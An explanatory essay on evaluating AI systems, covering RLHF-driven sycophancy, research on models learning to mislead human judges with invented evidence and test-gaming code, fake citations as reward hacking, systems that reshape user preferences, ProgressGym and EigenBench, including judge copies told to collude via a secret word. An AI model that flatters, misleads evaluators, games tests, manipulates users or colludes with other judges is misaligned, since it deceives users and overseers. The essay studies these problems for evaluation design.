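Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a policy with a reward model fitted to human judgments.) They measure sycophancy as the share of answers that endorse a user's false belief. In the simplest case, the reward model gives one score to every answer that agrees and another to every answer that corrects the user. Their result then becomes:

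odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(pressure × reward gap)

The reward gap is the score for agreeing with a false belief minus the score for correcting it, and the pressure is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a model endorses the belief 30% of the time before training and the gap is 0.5. Training raises that rate to 41% with a pressure of 1 and to 76% with a pressure of 4. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 7% even at a pressure of 4, so a model that rarely endorses the belief before training is less at risk.

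Real scores vary within each group, and a few very high ones can reverse the result. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.15. If 30% of answers agree before training, that share falls to 28% at a pressure of 0.5, but rises to 34% at a pressure of 1 and 77% at 2. A tester who looked only at the average scores, or only at a lightly trained model, would wrongly conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

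Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that rewards often favoured agreement with the user, and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. To use the penalty, a developer has to recognise when a user's belief is false, which is easier when the belief is about arithmetic than when it is about a plan to leave a job.

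Testers can measure sycophancy without asking people whether they approve of the model's answers. They ask the model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a false belief about the answer. If the model gets only the second wrong, the user's belief probably changed its answer, but if it gets both wrong, it may lack the knowledge to answer.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

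*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compares approval with correctness on two tasks that have known answers. In the first, a model answers a two-choice question about a long story and argues for its answer. In the second, it writes a program.

They trained the story model in two ways, using either a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments or a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they based the reward on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of only 2.4 simple tests.

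People then judged the answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five readers had three minutes for each story question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. Everyone earned more for judging correctly.

| Training | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
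| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. Neither group had become lazier. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

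The trained story model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the checks people tended to run. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

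Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much of this would happen in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the stories, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. When the critics repeated the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

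The critics then reran the version with the general reward model, using the full stories and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. In another run, they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but other changes must account for part of the difference. The critics didn't repeat the human judging or rerun the other two versions. In the programming version, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

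*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes the original team's reply. The team says that common training software also cuts off long texts, and that it withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long source either. That is a reasonable experiment, but the team's paper presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention these conditions. The results are still evidence that a model trained by a judge who can't check its answers gets better at persuading people who can check only briefly. How often this happens when the judge has the source is an open question. The critics accept that the incentive to mislead is real and has affected commercial systems trained on user feedback.

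*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an everyday case with the same structure. An invented reference looks as good as a real one until somebody looks it up, which takes a lot of work and which people who collect preferences usually skip.

### Judgments after time and research

One alternative to quick approval is to ask people for their judgment after they have had time to read, check and reconsider. For example, the answer key for the story questions came from having three to five people answer each question without a time limit. But Wen and colleagues consider panels of experts with unlimited time too expensive for large-scale training or testing.

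With 100 hours of human work, a tester can collect 2,000 three-minute judgments or 100 one-hour judgments. For an approval rate near 50%, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points with the quick judgments and 5 with the slow ones. But if haste makes people approve 15 points too often, the estimate from the quick judgments will be about 15 points too high despite its small standard error.

A tester can combine quick judgments with careful research. Suppose people quickly approve 72% of 1,000 answers. The tester picks 100 of these answers at random and pays for an hour of research on each. The quick judges had approved 70 of the 100, but the researchers approve only 55. The quick approval rate was 15 points too high on this sample, so the tester subtracts 15 points from 72% to get a corrected rate of 57% for all 1,000.

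In 2018, Owain Evans and colleagues proposed training a program on many quick judgments and a few slow ones to predict what people would conclude after deliberating. The program can still be wrong about new kinds of questions, and the tester will find out only by collecting more slow judgments.

Extra time also doesn't settle every question. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, leaving out people's quick answers didn't make the rest more consistent. People who research an answer with help from the system being tested, or from one trained like it, may only become more confident in its mistakes.

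### Later satisfaction and expert checks

Asking people later can reveal what nobody could have known at the start. A month after a trip, Nadia knows about the baggage fees and can say whether she regrets the fare. She can also tell the tester better than any expert could how much 90 nights away from home would bother her.

The tester has to wait for these answers, and by then the developer may have replaced the system. Later satisfaction also depends on luck, because a sensible booking can end in a cancelled flight. Nadia knows only how her own trip went, so she can't tell whether another assistant would have done better. The tester can deal with these last two problems by randomly assigning users to two assistants and comparing the groups.

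Missing answers are harder to deal with. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied and half of them answer the survey, while only a quarter of the 400 dissatisfied users do. The tester receives 300 satisfied replies and 100 dissatisfied ones and reports 75% satisfaction when the true figure is 60%. The error can also favour the worse system if more of its unhappy users leave before the survey.

Experts can find mistakes that users would miss, such as a wrong dose or a bug that appears only with unusual input. But their time is expensive, and they can check whether an answer is true more easily than whether it is what the user wanted. Even MultiPref's experts disagreed with each other about half the time. Experts can also be misled. Wen and colleagues point out that a developer who spot-checks a few answers has the same weaknesses as other human evaluators.

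Reading a model's internal activity might one day take less work than checking its answers. The same team tried a probe, a small program meant to detect signs of a wrong answer inside the model. The probe separated correct from incorrect programs almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had learned from human-like feedback. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* attributes such a result to the probe failing to carry over from one task to another, which leaves open whether a better probe could find a signal in the model.

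### When the system changes what people want

All three alternatives assume that the system does not change the person's preferences. Suppose a news service measures its readers' satisfaction every week on a scale from 0 to 10. It can give a reader the careful reporting she likes, which scores 6 every week. Or it can steer her towards angry stories, which score 4 for the first ten weeks and 9 after that, once she has come to like them. Over a year, the first plan totals 312 points and the second 418. If the service trains its system to maximise satisfaction over the year, the system will learn to change her preferences.

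A survey at the end of the year wouldn't show a problem, because she is satisfied by then. By her original standards, the angry stories might be worth only 2 points a week, which would give the second plan 124 points for the year. Scoring every system by people's original tastes would catch this case. But it would also penalise a system that taught her to enjoy difficult books, even if she was glad of the change.

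In 2024, Micah Carroll, one of the critics of the story experiment, and other colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when its user's preferences can change. Each one either left room for undesirable influence on the user or was overly cautious. Pettigrew's proposal to weigh past, present and future selves has a further difficulty here, because the system can influence which future self is counted.

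A tester can at least measure whether a system changes people. The tester gives the system to some users, chosen at random, and not to others, and asks everyone the same questions about their tastes before and after. If the two groups change by different amounts, the system is the likely cause. This doesn't show whether the change is good. To judge that, the tester could ask users beforehand which changes they would welcome, or describe the change to people who haven't used the system and ask whether they approve of it.

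### ProgressGym's three tests

Values also change over generations, even without AI. A model that fits today's values perfectly may preserve mistakes that people would otherwise have corrected. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, use history to test how alignment methods cope with such change. They trained two language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on each century's writing, using 38 gigabytes of text from the years 1221 to 2022. These 18 models stand in for the people of their time.

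To compare values, the team puts 5,104 questions to a model about moral dilemmas, principles and views of the world. It turns the answers into a list of 19 numbers, one for each dimension of value. It then compares two models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when their lists have the same proportions and lower when they differ. There are three tests:

- **PG-Follow** gives an alignment method new information about preferences in each century. The score is the similarity between the model it trains and the stand-in for the same century.
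- **PG-Predict** gives the method the same kind of information but rewards similarity to the values of later centuries.
- **PG-Coevolve** lets influence run both ways. The AI learns from the stand-in, and the stand-in then trains on the AI's output before the next century begins. The score compares the values that result with those of actual history.

PG-Predict's score gives more weight to the distant future. For each century, it takes the model's best similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up the results. Suppose one model's similarities to three successive centuries are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Each is higher than any later one, so the score is their sum, 2.4. A model with similarities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 gets 1.0 for every century, for a total of 3.0.

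The second model scores higher because the tests count later values as better. That seems right for the abolition of slavery, one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, but it is an assumption that the tests can't confirm. A model that anticipated a moral improvement people have yet to make would lose points for differing from 21st-century values.

The stand-ins are also rough. The texts are more than 99% English and come from people who could write and whose work survived. Each model began as Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so the 13th-century model may reflect knowledge and values that nobody had then. ProgressGym is best suited to showing whether a method can track changing values at all. PG-Coevolve is the most relevant of the three to the news service's problem, because its score accounts for the system's own influence.

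### EigenBench, step by step

Slow judgments, later surveys and historical archives all need a lot of material from people. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICLR, attempts to measure values without correct labels by having language models judge one another. The tester supplies a group of models, a set of everyday situations and a written set of values called a constitution, such as a list of criteria for kindness. The method then has five steps.

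1. **Collect answers.** Two models respond to the same situation. They don't know the criteria, or even that anyone will judge them.
2. **Judge them.** A third model reads the constitution, comments on each answer separately and then picks the better one or declares a tie. It doesn't know which models wrote them. It judges the pair in both orders, and if it picks opposite winners, the result counts as a tie.
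3. **Fit strengths.** A version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties estimates how strong each model looks to each judge. Judges may interpret kindness differently, so each one has its own set of strengths.
4. **Build a trust matrix.** Each row belongs to a judge, and each entry is roughly the chance that this judge would pick a given model's answer as the best of all. Every row adds up to 1.
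5. **Reweight the judges.** All judges start with equal weight. The method averages their rows to score the models, uses those scores as the judges' new weights, and repeats until the scores stop changing.

Suppose there are three models and no ties. When A is the judge, the models' strengths are 6, 3 and 1, so A would prefer its own answer to B's with probability 6/9, or 67%. Dividing each strength by the total of 10 gives the first row of the matrix.

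| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

With equal weights, A's score is the average of its column, (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.40. B and C both score 0.30. In the second round, A's judgments have a weight of 0.40 and B's and C's have a weight of 0.30 each, so C's score becomes 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 0.7, or 0.28.

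| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.420 | 0.300 | 0.280 |
| 3 | 0.430 | 0.302 | 0.268 |
| Final | 0.444 | 0.306 | 0.250 |

Another round would not change the scores in the final row. These scores, t, satisfy t = tT, where T is the trust matrix. This makes t an eigenvector of T, which gives the method its name. If the next judge were repeatedly picked at random, using the current judge's row of T as the probabilities, a model's score would be the share of the time it spent as judge.

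The last conversion puts the scores on an Elo-like scale:

rating = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(number of models × score)

Here A gets 1550, B 1485 and C 1450. With equal weights, B and C tied. Reweighting put B ahead because A and B both rank B above C, and both are trusted more than C is.

This makes sense only if models that fit the constitution better are also better judges of it. Chang and colleagues make this their key premise, but they accept that whether it holds probably depends on the trait. It may hold for kindness, for example, but not necessarily for plain speaking.

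### The checks on EigenBench

In the main test, eight models made around 30,000 comparisons over 1,000 questions from the internet forum Reddit. Asking models to rate themselves is simpler, but it gave quite different results in a test of five models. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness and came fourth on EigenBench, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest marks of the five and came second.

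To compare the method with human judgment, seven volunteers judged answers using the same procedure as the models. According to the EigenBench conference slides, two people's ways of judging differed on average about as much as a person's and a model's. Chang and colleagues conclude that the method's judgments align closely with those of people.

Seven volunteers is a small sample, and equal average distances don't show that the models represent everyone. Suppose half the population thinks kindness means frankness, the other half thinks it means gentleness, and the two views are 2 units apart. Two random people are then 1 unit apart on average. If every model matched the second group, the average distance between a person and a model would also be 1, although the models would represent only half of the people.

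The other check used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology with known answers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking matched the order of the models' true accuracy for 93 of the 105 pairs of models (89%). Chang and colleagues estimate that a match this close would occur by chance about once in 100,000 times.

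The method therefore recovered real information about which models were better at science. But beating a random order is easy when models differ greatly in ability, and ranking them by release date or price might also have done well. The result would be more impressive if the method beat such a simple ranking or correctly ordered models of nearly equal ability.

Success on science questions also doesn't automatically carry over to values. Each GPQA question has one right answer and three wrong ones. Two models that know the answer will agree, while two that guess wrongly and independently will agree only a third of the time, so agreement is a sign of being right. Agreement about kindness is weaker evidence, since models may agree because they learned from similar text or were trained on similar human ratings.

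Reweighting the judges can't remove an error they all share. If every row of the trust matrix were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the final scores would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 whatever the weights. If every judge mistook flattery for kindness, a flattering model like the withdrawn GPT-4o would rank first, and their close agreement would make the result look reliable.

A judge that strongly favours itself can cause the opposite problem. Suppose C's row in the example changes from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. A and B rate C no higher than before, but C's final score rises from 0.25 to 0.50, which puts it in first place. Hiding the models' names makes it harder for a judge to favour itself, although it may still recognise its own style or prefer it without recognising it.

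Chang and colleagues tested a deliberate version of this. They told some copies of a model to include a secret word in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. As they added up to five such copies to a group of three honest participants, the copies' scores rose quickly, but the honest participants' scores relative to one another hardly changed. The copies didn't always follow the instruction, and the researchers expect that a more forceful one would let the copies dominate the ranking once they were in the majority. A tester should therefore control which models judge, and compare the result with one that gives every judge equal weight.

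They also changed the situations. These are the kindness ratings of five models on the Reddit questions, on requests from volunteers who were chatting with an AI, and on moral dilemmas written by a language model:

| Model | Reddit | Chat requests | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1567 | 1568 | 1543 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1460 | 1538 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1478 | 1403 | 1433 |
| Grok 4 | 1468 | 1559 | 1493 |
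| DeepSeek v3 | 1419 | 1448 | 1468 |

Gemini came first each time, but Grok gained 91 points and moved from fourth place to second when the questions came from chats instead of Reddit. A report of a kindness rating should therefore describe the situations used to measure it, because the rating depends on them just as an Arena rating depends on what users ask. Adding one or two models to the group had a smaller effect. Grok's rating rose by up to 23 points, and the ratings of the other original models moved by 10 or less.

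Ratings of how well a model follows a constitution may partly reflect the general quality of its answers. Among two Claude and two GPT models, Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest both on Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on OpenAI's rules for its own models. It may fit both, since the two documents have much in common. But it may also write better answers in general, which may lead judges to rate them highly on any criterion. Testers could check this with a constitution that asks for something a good assistant wouldn't normally do, such as being curt. If the same model still comes first, the rating mostly reflects general quality.

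### How many human labels a model judge can save

A tester who doesn't want to rely on consensus can have a model judge most of the answers, have people label a random sample, and use the sample to correct the judge. The correction from 72% to 57% above used the same method, with quick judges instead of a model. As Moritz Hardt summarises, correcting the judge saves at most half of the human labels when the tested model is at least as good as the judge.

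To see why, suppose the tested model answers yes-or-no questions, and the judge marks an answer right when the judge would have given the same one. If the judge's verdicts cost nothing and the tester weights them in the best way, the share of human labels saved is the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The figures in the table are for a judge and a tested model that make their mistakes independently.

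| Accuracy of tested model | Accuracy of judge | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 39% |
| 90% | 80% | 17% |
| 99% | 99% | 49% |

When the judge is much more accurate than the tested model, a disagreement nearly always means that the tested model is wrong. When they are equally accurate, either may be wrong, and only a person can tell which. If both are 99% accurate, using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by close to half, which is Hardt's limit. The reduction is smaller if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, because the judge will then mark many wrong answers as correct.

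Model judges are thus most useful for testing models weaker than themselves. Developers most want to test the newest and strongest systems, and often no better model exists to judge them. If such a test would need 1,000 careful human labels without a model judge, it still needs at least 500 with one. For questions of value, those labels have to come from people who had the time and information to judge well.
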